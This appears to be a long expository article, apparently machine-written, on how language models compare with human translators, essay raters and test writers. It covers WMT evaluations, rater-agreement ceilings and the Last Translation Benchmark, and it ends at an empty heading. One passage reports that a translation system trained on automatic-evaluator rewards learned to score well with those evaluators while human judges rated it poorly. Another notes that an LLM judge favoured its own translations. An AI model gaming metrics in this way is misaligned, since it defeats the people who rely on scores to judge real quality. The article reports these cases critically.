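# Limits of Language Models in Translation, Essay Scoring, Test Writing and Reading Comprehension

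## What the four tasks require, and what "human level" means

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle human language. Researchers have long compared these programs with people on four tasks: translating a text, scoring an essay, writing test questions, and answering questions about a passage. On each task, some researchers have reported that the programs do worse than people. The usual explanation is that programs handle words well but miss shades of meaning, especially meaning that a writer leaves unstated. The programs are now mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and some of the reported gaps have closed.

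### The four tasks

Machine translation takes a text in one language and returns a text in another that should mean the same. Yvette Graham, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin who compared human and machine language skills in a 2023 chapter for the OECD, gives this example: "The car was brand new, but he still allowed me to drive it." Someone translating this into German has to know what "it" refers to, because a German pronoun must match its noun's gender. The pronoun is *es* if the car is translated as *das Auto* and *ihn* if it is translated as *der Wagen*. Human readers make the link without noticing. Graham still classes translation as specialist work for people, but classes reading a passage and answering questions on it as requiring average to high ability.

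Automated essay scoring takes an essay, usually with the prompt it answers, and returns a mark on a fixed scale. One of the main public collections holds eight sets of essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10, each essay marked by two human raters. A program can count some features that go with a good mark, such as length, correct spelling and varied vocabulary, but whether the reasons given support the claim depends on the essay's meaning. Graham points out that a qualified teacher's mark counts as correct by definition, so it is hard to say what it would mean to beat the teacher. Researchers can instead ask whether a program agrees with human raters as often as the raters agree with one another.

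In test writing, the input is a passage or topic, often with a description of the skill to test, and the output is a set of items. An item is one question with its answer options, and the wrong options are called distractors. A good distractor tempts someone who half understood the passage but is plainly wrong to anyone who understood it, so the writer has to foresee misreadings. People write bad items too. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found a question about what changes an object's motion whose answer key marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. The question came from SuperGLUE, a collection of English tests on which laboratories compared their models. An item needs both a correct key and discrimination, meaning that stronger test takers get it right more often than weaker ones, which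 nobody can measure until people have taken the test.

Reading comprehension means answering questions about a passage. SQuAD consists of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a span of text from the article, though the second version adds questions that the article does not answer. RACE uses multiple-choice questions from English exams in Chinese middle and high schools. Some questions can be answered by finding matching words in the passage, while others require combining sentences or inferring what the passage implies.

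### What words mean and what speakers mean

"Can you pass the salt?" is, by the conventions of English, a question about the hearer's ability. At a dinner table it is a request, and a guest who answers "yes" without passing the salt has understood the sentence but not what the speaker wanted. Semantics studies what words and sentences mean by convention, while pragmatics studies what a speaker conveys by using them on a particular occasion. The psychologist Herbert Clark says that the remark "This soup needs salt" can likewise be both an assertion about the soup and a request for the salt.

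The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) divides the subject into a "near side" and a "far side". The near side includes working out whom or what a pronoun refers to, as in the German translator's trouble with "it". The far side concerns what a speaker does or suggests beyond the literal statement, as in the salt example.

The main technical term for far-side meaning is *implicature*, which the philosopher H. P. Grice used in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) for something a speaker suggests without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She has not said that she will stay away, but Alan will take her to mean it. On Grice's account, he can work this out in steps. He presumes that Barb is cooperating in the conversation. Her reply would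 be irrelevant unless she thought that work would keep her from the party. She can expect him to see this and has done nothing to stop him from concluding it, so he can conclude that she means no.

Barb can withdraw the suggested "no" without contradicting herself by adding "But I might be able to leave early". She cannot withdraw what she literally said, because "I have to work, but I don't have to work" is a contradiction. Grice called this cancellation, and it gives a rough test for telling implicature from literal content. Similarly, "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all do, but a speaker can take that back by adding "indeed, all do".

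This is a problem for anyone who builds language tests. If a test asks whether Barb is going to the party, readers who answer "no" have gone by what she meant, and those who answer "the text does not say" have gone by her words. Grice's steps do not settle such cases mechanically, because critics have shown that they also lead to conclusions people do not draw. The reasoning that takes us from "some" to "not all" would also take us from "some" to "not several", and hardly anyone understands "some athletes smoke" that way. A test of implied meaning therefore depends on human judgements about what a speaker would normally mean, and those judgements differ.

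### How a language model produces text

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the text is complete. In training, engineers run the network over an enormous amount of text (half a trillion words for GPT-3, by Graham's figure) and adjust its values so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Further training on examples and ratings makes the model follow instructions. The same network can then translate, mark essays or write questions, depending on the prompt. Because of the randomness in picking tokens, the same essay can receive different marks on two runs. *Measuring Progress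 Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists this variation among the uncertainties that any comparison with people has to report.

Training of this kind favours likely text, and grammatical, idiomatic prose is likely text, so fluency is expected whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to what the words mean. But prediction need not be shallow. After the exchange between Alan and Barb, a story that continues "so Alan went to the party" is more likely to go on with "alone" than with "and danced with her", and a network can get that probability right only if something in it reflects the unspoken "no". Theories differ on whether a text predictor could ever understand, but fluent output is compatible with all of them.

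Correct answers are better evidence than fluency, but they can also mislead. Declerck and colleagues describe work on a task in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some models did surprisingly well without the sentence they were supposed to reason from, because the crowd workers who wrote the false conclusions had relied on a few obvious devices, such as negation, that gave the answer away. By contrast, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2023), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, tested seven kinds of non-literal meaning with materials chosen by experts. The largest models were highly accurate and, like people, tended to choose the literal reading when they were wrong. They did worse where the meaning depended on a breach of social expectations. Even these 2023 results are evidence against the idea that a text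 predictor cannot get beyond literal meaning.

### "Behind humans": which humans, which texts, which measure

*SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced its tests and reported that models scored nearly 20 points below people. Declerck and colleagues report that by 2023 the best systems had passed the human scores on six of the ten tests. Each result means little unless we know who the people were, what they read and how the researchers turned their answers into a score.

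On one SuperGLUE reading test, the human score came from crowd workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour; on six others, the workers earned $23.75 an hour after a short training phase. On another reading test, with true-or-false answers, the human score implies an error rate of 18.2%, and the pay is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the machines' lead. Comparing the same systems with a panel of experts would have made them look worse. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the system, and reporting the system's score as a percentile within that sample. That seems right for everyday reading, but it would set the bar very low for translation, since many such adults do not know both languages. The sensible comparison for translation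 is with professional translators.

Many reports leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images with language. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, which is the score of the specific people the system is compared with, but only one of the 49 states how long those people had. The term "human level" can also be used without any test takers. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* uses a five-level scale whose top level means replicating every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's expert group rated the language skills of models from November 2024 at level three, but models have changed a great deal since then.

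The choice of texts matters as much. Graham warns that a result holds only for the task and the kind of text tested, so a system that translates news well may do badly on medical documents or novels. Machines led on English tests in 2023, but people still beat them on every task of XTREME, which covers dozens of languages, and by 8 points overall. Overlap between training and test material can also inflate a score. Declerck and colleagues cite a question-answering system from the generation before today's LLMs that fell from 76% correct to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer appeared in its training data. On most of SuperGLUE, the systems took the full tests while people answered only a sample, often a random 100 questions, which on one test was 3% of the total.

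"Human level" also depends on how performance is measured. For most of SuperGLUE, the researchers based the "human" score on the majority answer of several workers, but on a test of word senses they averaged individual scores. In translation, automatic measures that count overlapping words can favour a system that people like less, so serious comparisons use human judges. In Error Span Annotation, for instance, annotators mark the errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence of 2023 did not establish that either models or people were better.

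### How disagreement among raters limits a system's score

Suppose raters mark essays pass or fail, every essay deserves one or the other, and each rater gives the deserved mark 90% of the time, making mistakes independently of the other raters. Two raters then agree 82% of the time, because they agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A program that never made a mistake would agree with any one rater only 90% of the time, because the rater would be wrong the other 10%. It would agree 97.2% of the time with the majority verdict of three raters, which is right that often.

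| Who marks the essays | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority of three other raters |
|---|---|---|
| A human rater, right 90% of the time | 82% | 87.8% |
| A program that is right 95% of the time | 86% | 92.5% |
| A program that is always right | 90% | 97.2% |

Figures from different columns are not comparable. A program exactly as good as a human rater would agree with the majority 87.8% of the time, but it would seem nearly six points better than people if its makers compared that figure with the 82% agreement between two humans.

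Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose they differ on 18 essays in 100 because one cares more about style and the other about argument. Any mark the program gives those essays will differ from at least one rater's, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 91%. More careful marking would not raise that limit.

The same reasoning can be used to set an upper limit on raters' accuracy from how often they agree. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) assumes that a rater is at least as likely as usual to be right when another rater is right. Two raters are then both right, and so agree, at least as often as the product of their accuracies. It follows that the square of the raters' average accuracy cannot exceed their average agreement, taken over all pairs and counting each rater's perfect agreement with itself. For two raters who agree 82% of the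 time, the limit is √((1 + 1 + 0.82 + 0.82) / 4), or about 95.4%. This limit is loose, since the raters in the example are right only 90% of the time, but it can be calculated without knowing the correct marks. A program with accuracy above 95.4% would certainly beat the average of those two raters.

Researchers often estimate a ceiling more simply. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which covers 20 language evaluation tasks, averages the match between each person's answers and the group's pooled answers, and warns that a model may exceed this estimate. In the essay example, for instance, the method gives 91% for three raters using plain percentage agreement, but a perfect program would reach 97.2%.

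Real raters can be much further apart. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people independently graded 168 images, and on average two of them gave the same grade 57.6% of the time. An automatic judge matched their majority grade 67.9% of the time, but the gap is smaller when the judge is compared with each person individually, as the people were with each other. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more. On this measure, the judge scored between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person, and pairs of people averaged 0.53. The judge was therefore about as good as one more human grader, on a task where human graders are not very consistent.

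When people rate items on a scale, a system's correlation with their average rating can be no higher than the square root of that average's reliability, which is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than noise. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) puts this ceiling at 0.737 for ratings of how safe streets look in pictures, with about seven raters per picture. Its model reached a correlation of 0.262. Disagreement among the raters explains why the ceiling is below 1, and the rest of the gap is due to the model.

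## General translation: the human-parity claim and the WMT tests

### The 2018 claim and its re-tests

In March 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. The team defined parity as no significant difference between people's quality scores for the system's translations and their scores for human translations of the same texts. The test texts came from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers give all participants the same unseen texts to translate and then rank the results. Bilingual crowd workers scored one sentence at a time, and Microsoft's best systems tied with professional translations the company had commissioned.

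Under this definition, careless raters make parity easier to reach, because noisier scores make a significant difference harder to find. Two research groups re-tested the claim within months.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk hired professional translators to judge whether a machine or a human translation better conveyed the Chinese original, showing them either isolated sentences or whole articles. On isolated sentences the translators had no significant preference, choosing the machine's version 50% of the time and the human's 41%. On whole articles they preferred the human version, 52% to 37%. Someone who sees a single sentence cannot tell whether it fits the rest of the text. In one article the machine gave the same phone service several different names, each of which looked acceptable in its own sentence.

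Antonio Toral and colleagues examined the original language of the test sentences. About half were Chinese translations of English news, so the system was in effect translating them back into English. This is easier because translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose. Parity disappeared on sentences first written in Chinese, where the human translations were significantly better. Toral's group also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and distinguished more sharply between human and machine translations. The human translations also had faults, a problem that has since become more important.

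WMT now uses only texts first written in the source language and shows its judges the surrounding document.

### Scoring one sentence with MQM and ESA

WMT's judges mark errors instead of just giving a score. For example, a German sports page might say "Der Vertrag läuft Ende März aus, doch der Verein will ihn nicht verlängern," which means "The contract runs out at the end of March, but the club does not want to extend it." A system might translate this as "The contract runs out at end of May, but the club does not want to extend it," which gets the month wrong and omits "the" before "end."

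Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator compares the translation with the German and highlights each error. "At end of" lacks an article, which is a minor error because everyone will still understand it. "May" is a major error because it gives the reader the wrong date. The annotator also assigns each error a category and subcategory, here Fluency/Grammar for the article and Accuracy/Mistranslation for the month. In a weighting that Google researchers introduced in 2021, a major error subtracts five points and a minor one usually subtracts one, so this sentence scores −6 on a scale where 0 is flawless.

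Error Span Annotation (ESA) begins with the same highlighting and the same two grades, but the annotator skips the categories and finishes by scoring the whole passage from 0 to 100. One annotator might give this sentence 60, and another 75 because only one word misleads. ESA is quicker than MQM, and it lets the annotator decide how much a wrong month matters in the text, whereas MQM deducts five points for it whether the text is a gossip column or a court summons.

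The organisers average each system's scores over all passages and test whether the differences between systems are statistically significant. Systems whose scores do not differ significantly share a cluster, so no translation scored significantly higher than those in the top cluster.

The averaging is necessary because annotators' scores vary so much. In *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for a given translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in several WMT rankings.

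### WMT25: the reference loses its place

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected the other 24 from LLMs and online translation services. Annotators judged 16 language pairs, 14 with ESA and two with MQM.

The organisers also chose harder texts. A model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone picked the most difficult news articles, social media threads and speech recordings, and people then removed the garbled ones. For English news, the organisers used only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than plain reporting. Ordinary text no longer shows which good systems are better. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that even an early version of their model translated more than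 90% of their training documents without a major error.

All the pairs except English–Italian, 15 of the 16, included a human reference, a translation that the organisers commissioned and entered under the same conditions as the systems. The reference was in the top cluster for six of those 15 pairs in 2025, compared with seven of 11 pairs in 2024 (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

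| Language pair | Human reference | Best system | Reference's rank | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 | translators |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 | translators |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 | translators or linguists |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 | selected crowd |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 | translators |
| English–Korean (MQM) | −1.9 | −2.5 | 1–3 | translators |
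| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 | selected crowd |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 | selected crowd |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 | university |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 | university |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 | selected crowd |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 | selected crowd |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 | university |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 | selected crowd |
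| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 | translators or linguists |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, or level with the best, in 14 of the 16 pairs, all except English–Chinese and English–Egyptian Arabic. It matched or beat the human reference in ten. The Maasai row means little, because the human translation scored below 10 out of 100, which suggests a problem with the translation or the judging.

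The pattern in the last column resembles what Toral's group found. The reference reached the top cluster in five of the six pairs judged by translators or linguists, but in one of the nine judged by university linguists, researchers and students, or by high-performing bilingual workers on a crowd platform. The languages and translation agencies also differed between these groups, so the judges may not be the cause. Even so, the results are weaker evidence against human translators than the count of six in 15 suggests. Kocmi and colleagues list only one annotator each for Czech–German and English–Czech.

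Speech was the hardest kind of text. The systems could work from automatic transcripts, which contain recognition errors, while the annotators judged the result against the video. Literary texts were the easiest. The top system for English–Estonian averaged 96.8 on them and 71.0 on speech. But the organisers had too few stories to filter for difficulty, and the English "literature" was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site. Counting errors also does not measure whether a translation keeps the author's voice, which expert readers have to judge.

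### Why the automatic ranking was wrong

Before the human results came in, the organisers published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which they based on automatic measures. They warned that such measures may favour systems that use similar measures to choose among their own drafts. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first in the automatic ranking for every human-judged language pair except English–Bhojpuri, but human judges put it in the top cluster for only three pairs. They gave its Egyptian Arabic translations 3.2 points out of 100. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that the automatic measures would probably miss.

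Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the training was to blame. The developers had rewarded Shy-hunyuan-MT for high scores from two automatic evaluators closely related to those in the ranking, so it had learned to get high scores from that kind of evaluator.

Even without such training, the older measures do badly when the translations are all good. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, checked whether automatic measures ranked eight WMT25 translations of each source text in the same order as the human scores did. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The best standard measure reached 0.05 for English–Chinese and 0.09 for English–Russian, while LLMs that compared the translations in pairs reached 0.23 and 0.31. These figures are low partly because the WMT25 annotators disagreed.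 Their scores for English–Chinese correlated at only 0.23 with one another, so even a perfect evaluator could not have matched them closely.

### How good are the human references?

Professional translation agencies made the WMT25 references from a written brief. The agencies differed between language pairs because the sponsors did, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that quality may therefore vary between languages. They add that the references may not have been checked and revised as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published book. The Russian reference, for example, looks weak. Human judges gave it 70.5, and it had the lowest average of the 13 references that two LLM judges scored.

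Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined the references in WMT's MQM campaigns from 2022 to 2024, in which annotators marked the reference's errors just as they marked the systems'. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that the 2018 claim was several years early. In 2024 it came first in none of three. Between 19% and 87% of the reference's passages contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. Its lowest rank was 12th out of 16, for Chinese–English in 2023.

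*REBEAL* claims in its subtitle that human references "are no longer the best translation". The WMT25 results do not support such a sweeping claim, because the reference ranked first in both language pairs that annotators judged with MQM that year. In one of those pairs, Japanese–Chinese, it had ranked second in 2024. The reference's rank changes with the texts, agencies and annotators, which are different every year.

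Errors in a reference also distort automatic scores that rely on it. To measure this, Kim and colleagues damaged good references in seven controlled ways and checked whether eight common measures detected the errors. Swapped names were the hardest to detect, as when "Vicente Siso's painting" became "Pablo Picasso's painting". Even the two most robust reference-based measures scored the version with the wrong name higher about a quarter of the time. Among nine systems, such swaps reversed the order of up to eight of the 36 possible pairs.

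### Judging translations side by side

In ordinary ESA, an annotator sees one translation at a time and may miss an error that a better version would have revealed. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) put several translations of the same document on one screen. The annotator marks errors in each, then scores each from 0 to 100 in steps of five, with a written description for every band. The contract sentence above might score between 45 and 60, the band for translations that convey the main ideas but contain noticeable inaccuracies. Because the scores are absolute, the organisers can still average them and need no statistical model to produce a ranking from separate comparisons.

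Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on ten English–Japanese translations from WMT25, one of them human, with professional translators as annotators. Showing three translations per screen worked best, reducing the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points.

The human translation also ranked lower in the new test than at WMT25, where it had been alone in first place for English–Japanese, 3.4 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It now came between third and fifth, behind Gemini and another system, Algharb, in every condition. The side-by-side display cannot explain the drop, since the human translation's worst result, fifth place, came when annotators saw one translation at a time. But the new test also used different annotators, left out the literary passages and redefined the scale, and any of these changes could have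 reversed the order.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found that results depend on the evaluation method. WMT's own ESA scores divided a sample of eight systems into two clusters, one containing seven systems, while the study's more detailed protocol divided them into seven clusters. The order of the systems depended on which quality the annotators measured, and the study found that the machines now surpass the human reference on accuracy.

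### WMT26: post-edited and from-scratch translations

The organisers rebuilt the test for 2026, with plans for side-by-side human evaluation and "dynamic sampling", which gives more of the annotators' time to the leading systems (WMT26, 2026). *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can work. Annotators first score every system on a few texts. A program then repeatedly picks the next system to score, with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader gets twice as many judgements as the second-placed system and ten times as many as the tenth.

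Some systems are then scored on more texts than others, and perhaps on harder ones. To correct for that, the researchers treat each score as the sum of the system's quality, the text's difficulty and random noise. They estimate quality and difficulty from the existing scores, use those estimates to fill in the missing scores, and compare all systems on the same texts.

Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists the findings paper under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The released data contain 102,060 annotations and 561,481 marked errors for 48 systems, according to *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), and major and minor errors are almost equally common.

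The human translations changed as well. WMT26's organisers encouraged translators to post-edit (correct a machine's draft) and left many language pairs without a human reference. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used an LLM, GPT-4.1 mini, to search every entry for errors and ranked the entries by the result. Post-edited human translations, available for six pairs, had an average rank of 1.3. Human translations from scratch, available for seven pairs, had an average rank of 13.3 out of about 30 entries.

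A language model assigned these ranks before the human scores were released, so they do not establish where human judges placed either kind of translation. Kim, Park and Kim suggest that the post-edited texts may have ranked higher because they were more polished, or simply because the evaluator favours translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as post-edited machine output does. They leave the question to the human evaluation.

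### Beating a reference and beating an expert

On general texts, translation systems no longer always lag behind people. In nine of the 15 WMT25 language pairs with a reference, at least one system did significantly better than a human translation bought from an agency, and in a tenth, English–Korean, two systems tied with it. In the other five, the human translation was better than every system, by ten points for Icelandic.

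Systems have improved since, but it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap they have closed. The Tencent Hunyuan Team reports that its current model scores 91.5 out of 100 on 64 less widely supported languages paired with Chinese, up from 63.9 for the previous version. But the scores come from two LLM judges, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also took part as a translator and came first in the team's overall comparison. Such scores can show that a system has stopped failing in a language, but they are a poor way to find out whether it now translates better than a good Icelandic translator.

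A system that clearly beats the reference has beaten only one translation from one agency. The comparison also favors the machines, because each language pair had one human translation and about 18 machine translations, and the headline result compares the human translation with the best machine one. The best of 18 human translations would presumably have beaten the average human one too. This selection effect cannot explain the whole result, since the same model led in 14 pairs.

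A closer reading can also change how the human translation ranks. For English–Serbian, a machine translation researcher with experience of human translation rescored 40 documents, marking both errors and passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded fully natural. The human translation, sixth in the official ranking, was about level with the second- and third-placed systems in the new one. These natural departures from the wording made up 4.2% of its words, against about 3.5% for Gemini, but Gemini still had fewer errors and a better score. This result comes from one reader. It suggests that the official judges undervalued the human translation but picked the right winner.

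A stronger test would compare a system's translation with one written by a specialist and revised by a second specialist, and have other specialists judge both. WMT25 did not do this. Its averages also barely reflect the rare sentences that nearly every system gets wrong, which the *Last Translation Benchmark* aims to collect.

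## The Last Translation Benchmark: examples that most systems mistranslate

In May 2026, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) opened a website where volunteers could try to write text that up to ten leading translation systems would mistranslate. By September 1, they had accepted 3,456 examples in 109 languages from 307 people at 207 institutions. They call the collection the *Last Translation Benchmark*, a name they admit is hyperbole. Unlike the WMT tests, which rank systems by average quality, it lists specific things that most systems cannot yet do and provides a way to check when a system can do them.

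### How an example gets in

A contributor picks two languages, enters a text and writes a correct translation. (About 5% of the examples use an image, a recording or a video.) The site then shows translations by up to ten systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, two Claude models and Google Translate. The contributor looks for mistakes that several systems share and writes one or more verification rules, which are conditions that any translation of this text must satisfy. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks whether each translation satisfies each rule, and a translation passes only if it satisfies all of them. The site accepts the submission only if the contributor's translation passes and at most two of the systems' translations do.

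Contributors needed ten attempts on average to find a text that met these conditions. They were trying to break the systems and usually failed.

A second contributor, fluent in both languages, then checks that the mistake would matter to a reader and that an expert translator could have avoided it with the same information. Many systems would mistranslate "We looked for a match", but the guidelines forbid it unless the contributor adds context, because nobody could tell whether the speaker wants to light a fire or play a game.

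The accepted examples average 20 words of text and 1.8 rules. Of these, 73% go from another language into English, 14% from English into another language, and the rest do not involve English. German has 354 examples and Telugu 299, while 31 languages have only one each.

### The nurses and the grandmother

One contributor asked for a Czech version of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The English word "nurses" can refer to men or women, but these nurses must be men because they hold a men's record. The usual Czech word for a nurse is *sestra*, which also means "sister" and is grammatically feminine. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all used its plural, *sestry*, with feminine forms of "two" and "new", so a Czech reader would think the record holders are women.

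The contributor wrote *dva noví zdravotníci*, which is masculine throughout but slightly less precise, because a *zdravotník* can be any kind of health worker. The verification rule bars *sestra* and similar words because they imply women, and all three automatic translations break it.

The Czech in this example is easy. The hard part is using the last words of the sentence to choose a noun near its beginning. An LLM that grades the translation for general quality has to make the same connection, and may miss it for the same reason the translator did. But if the grader is given the rule, it only has to look for one word. The method depends on this difference, because it lets a model check translations it could not have produced.

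The second example depends on what a speaker means by a word in context. At a Korean apple stall, the seller calls a customer *halmeoni*, literally "grandmother", a respectful way to address an elderly woman one doesn't know. Most systems translated it as "Grandma", so in English the seller appears to be haggling with a relative. The contributor used "ma'am". Under the rule, a translation may use any natural form of address, or none, as long as it doesn't make the customer a member of the seller's family.

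### Pass rates

Zouhar and colleagues compared 29 systems on 911 text-only examples, selected to favour the most difficult and to balance the language pairs. The table shows some of the results. Qwen 3.7 Plus, a model from Alibaba, was the verifier for the first column and the judge for the second. As the judge, it scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing the rules. Human annotators scored a smaller sample for the last two columns.

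| Translator | Passes all rules (%) | LLM judge's score | Annotators' score without rules | Annotators' score with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.8 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9 | 87.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9 | 89.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 15.0 | 82.8 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.7 | 91.6 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 9.4 | 81.3 | 57.7 | 45.3 |
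| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.2 | 82.2 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Google Translate | 1.6 | 66.0 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The human contributors' pass rate is 99.8% because their translations had to pass to get into the collection. The systems' pass rates also partly reflect the design. At most two of the ten systems on the site could pass any example, so if all ten translated every text, their pass rates could add up to at most 200 points, an average of 20% each, however good the systems were. They add up to about 128 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol account for 74 of those.

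The other 19 systems were not used to select the examples, so this ceiling does not apply to them. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 19.4%. The examples are therefore hard even for systems that contributors never saw, although several of the 19 are closely related to the ten on the site.

Pass rates vary modestly with the choice of verifier. Across six verifiers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate ranges from 37.3% to 43.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 28.2% to 36.2%. Two of the smaller verifiers, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, rejected 9% to 10% of the human translations, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and a human reviewer had already approved. Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between 42% and 2%, but they make small differences between systems unreliable.

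### Human annotators and LLM judges

The person who wrote the rules also wrote the human translation, which might make that translation look better than it is. To check for this, Zouhar and colleagues gave 317 examples in 19 language pairs to 22 annotators fluent in both languages. The annotators scored the translations using the side-by-side version of Error Span Annotation, first without the rules and then again with the rules on screen.

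Without the rules, the human translations scored 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.0. With the rules, the human score rose to 90.8 and Gemini's fell to 68.1, widening the gap from 4.4 points to 22.7. The annotators had apparently marked down things in the human translations that they accepted once they read the contributor's reasons.

Zouhar and colleagues suggest that annotators and contributors may disagree about how much a given problem matters. Alternatively, the annotators may have overlooked some errors until they read the rules. Either way, the first comparison is fairer, because the rules favour their author's own translation. There, that translation leads the best system by a small margin and Google Translate by 42 points.

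The rules changed the gaps between the seven translators the annotators scored, but the annotators ranked them in the same order both times. The verifiers' order differs from the annotators' in only one of the 21 pairs, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.905. Agreement with the annotators is 0.349 for LLM judges without the rules and 0.162 for standard automatic measures.

The LLM judges rated the failing translations as good. Their instructions defined 65 to 80 as "good" and 85 to 100 as "very good". Qwen 3.7 Plus gave Google Translate 66.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 89.7, and Qwen rated ten systems above the human translations. It gave its highest average, 91.6, to its own translations, but failed 87% of them when given the rules.

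CometKiwi, a metric trained on human ratings to grade translations without a reference, did even worse. It gave the human translations the lowest average score of all 30 entries and Google Translate the second highest. It seems to give higher scores to translations that stay close to the wording of the source, though literal translation is often the mistake in these texts.

### What happens when the translator has the rules

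Zouhar and colleagues then repeated the test with the verification rules included in the translation instructions. The language models' average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When each model instead wrote its own rules for a text before translating it, the average was only 13.0%.

The first result shows that the models can often produce an acceptable translation. A model told that the nurses must not be *sestry* can easily find a masculine noun. Without that help, it had failed to connect the nurses with the men's record, or perhaps to treat the connection as important enough to override the usual word.

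But many of the rules also give away the answer. In French slang, *mon pain*, literally "my bread", means "my crush", and the contributor's rule supplies that translation. A model that copies it passes whether or not it has seen the expression before, so passing isn't evidence of a hidden ability. The test is also lenient, because the verifier checks only what the rules mention. The 89.8% therefore measures how well a translator follows a checklist it has already read. The models' translations also became more similar to the contributors' in wording, rising from 50.1 to 64.2 on chrF, which measures how many short letter sequences two texts share.

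Other rules describe an effect and leave the translator to find the words. In one German recording, a speaker sarcastically tells someone, roughly, "Well, you managed that brilliantly." The rule requires the English to make the sarcasm clear without replacing it with open criticism such as "you screwed that job up". Because the average covers both kinds of rule, we can't tell from it how much of the jump comes from copying.

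The 13.0% is cleaner evidence because those models received no outside help. To write a useful rule for the nurse sentence, a model has to foresee that *sestra* will be a trap, and a model that foresees this will probably avoid it anyway. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extra reasoning. They also report that reviewers typically rejected LLM-generated examples and rules submitted by volunteers as too generic or as missing the main difficulty.

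### A more detailed test with film quotations

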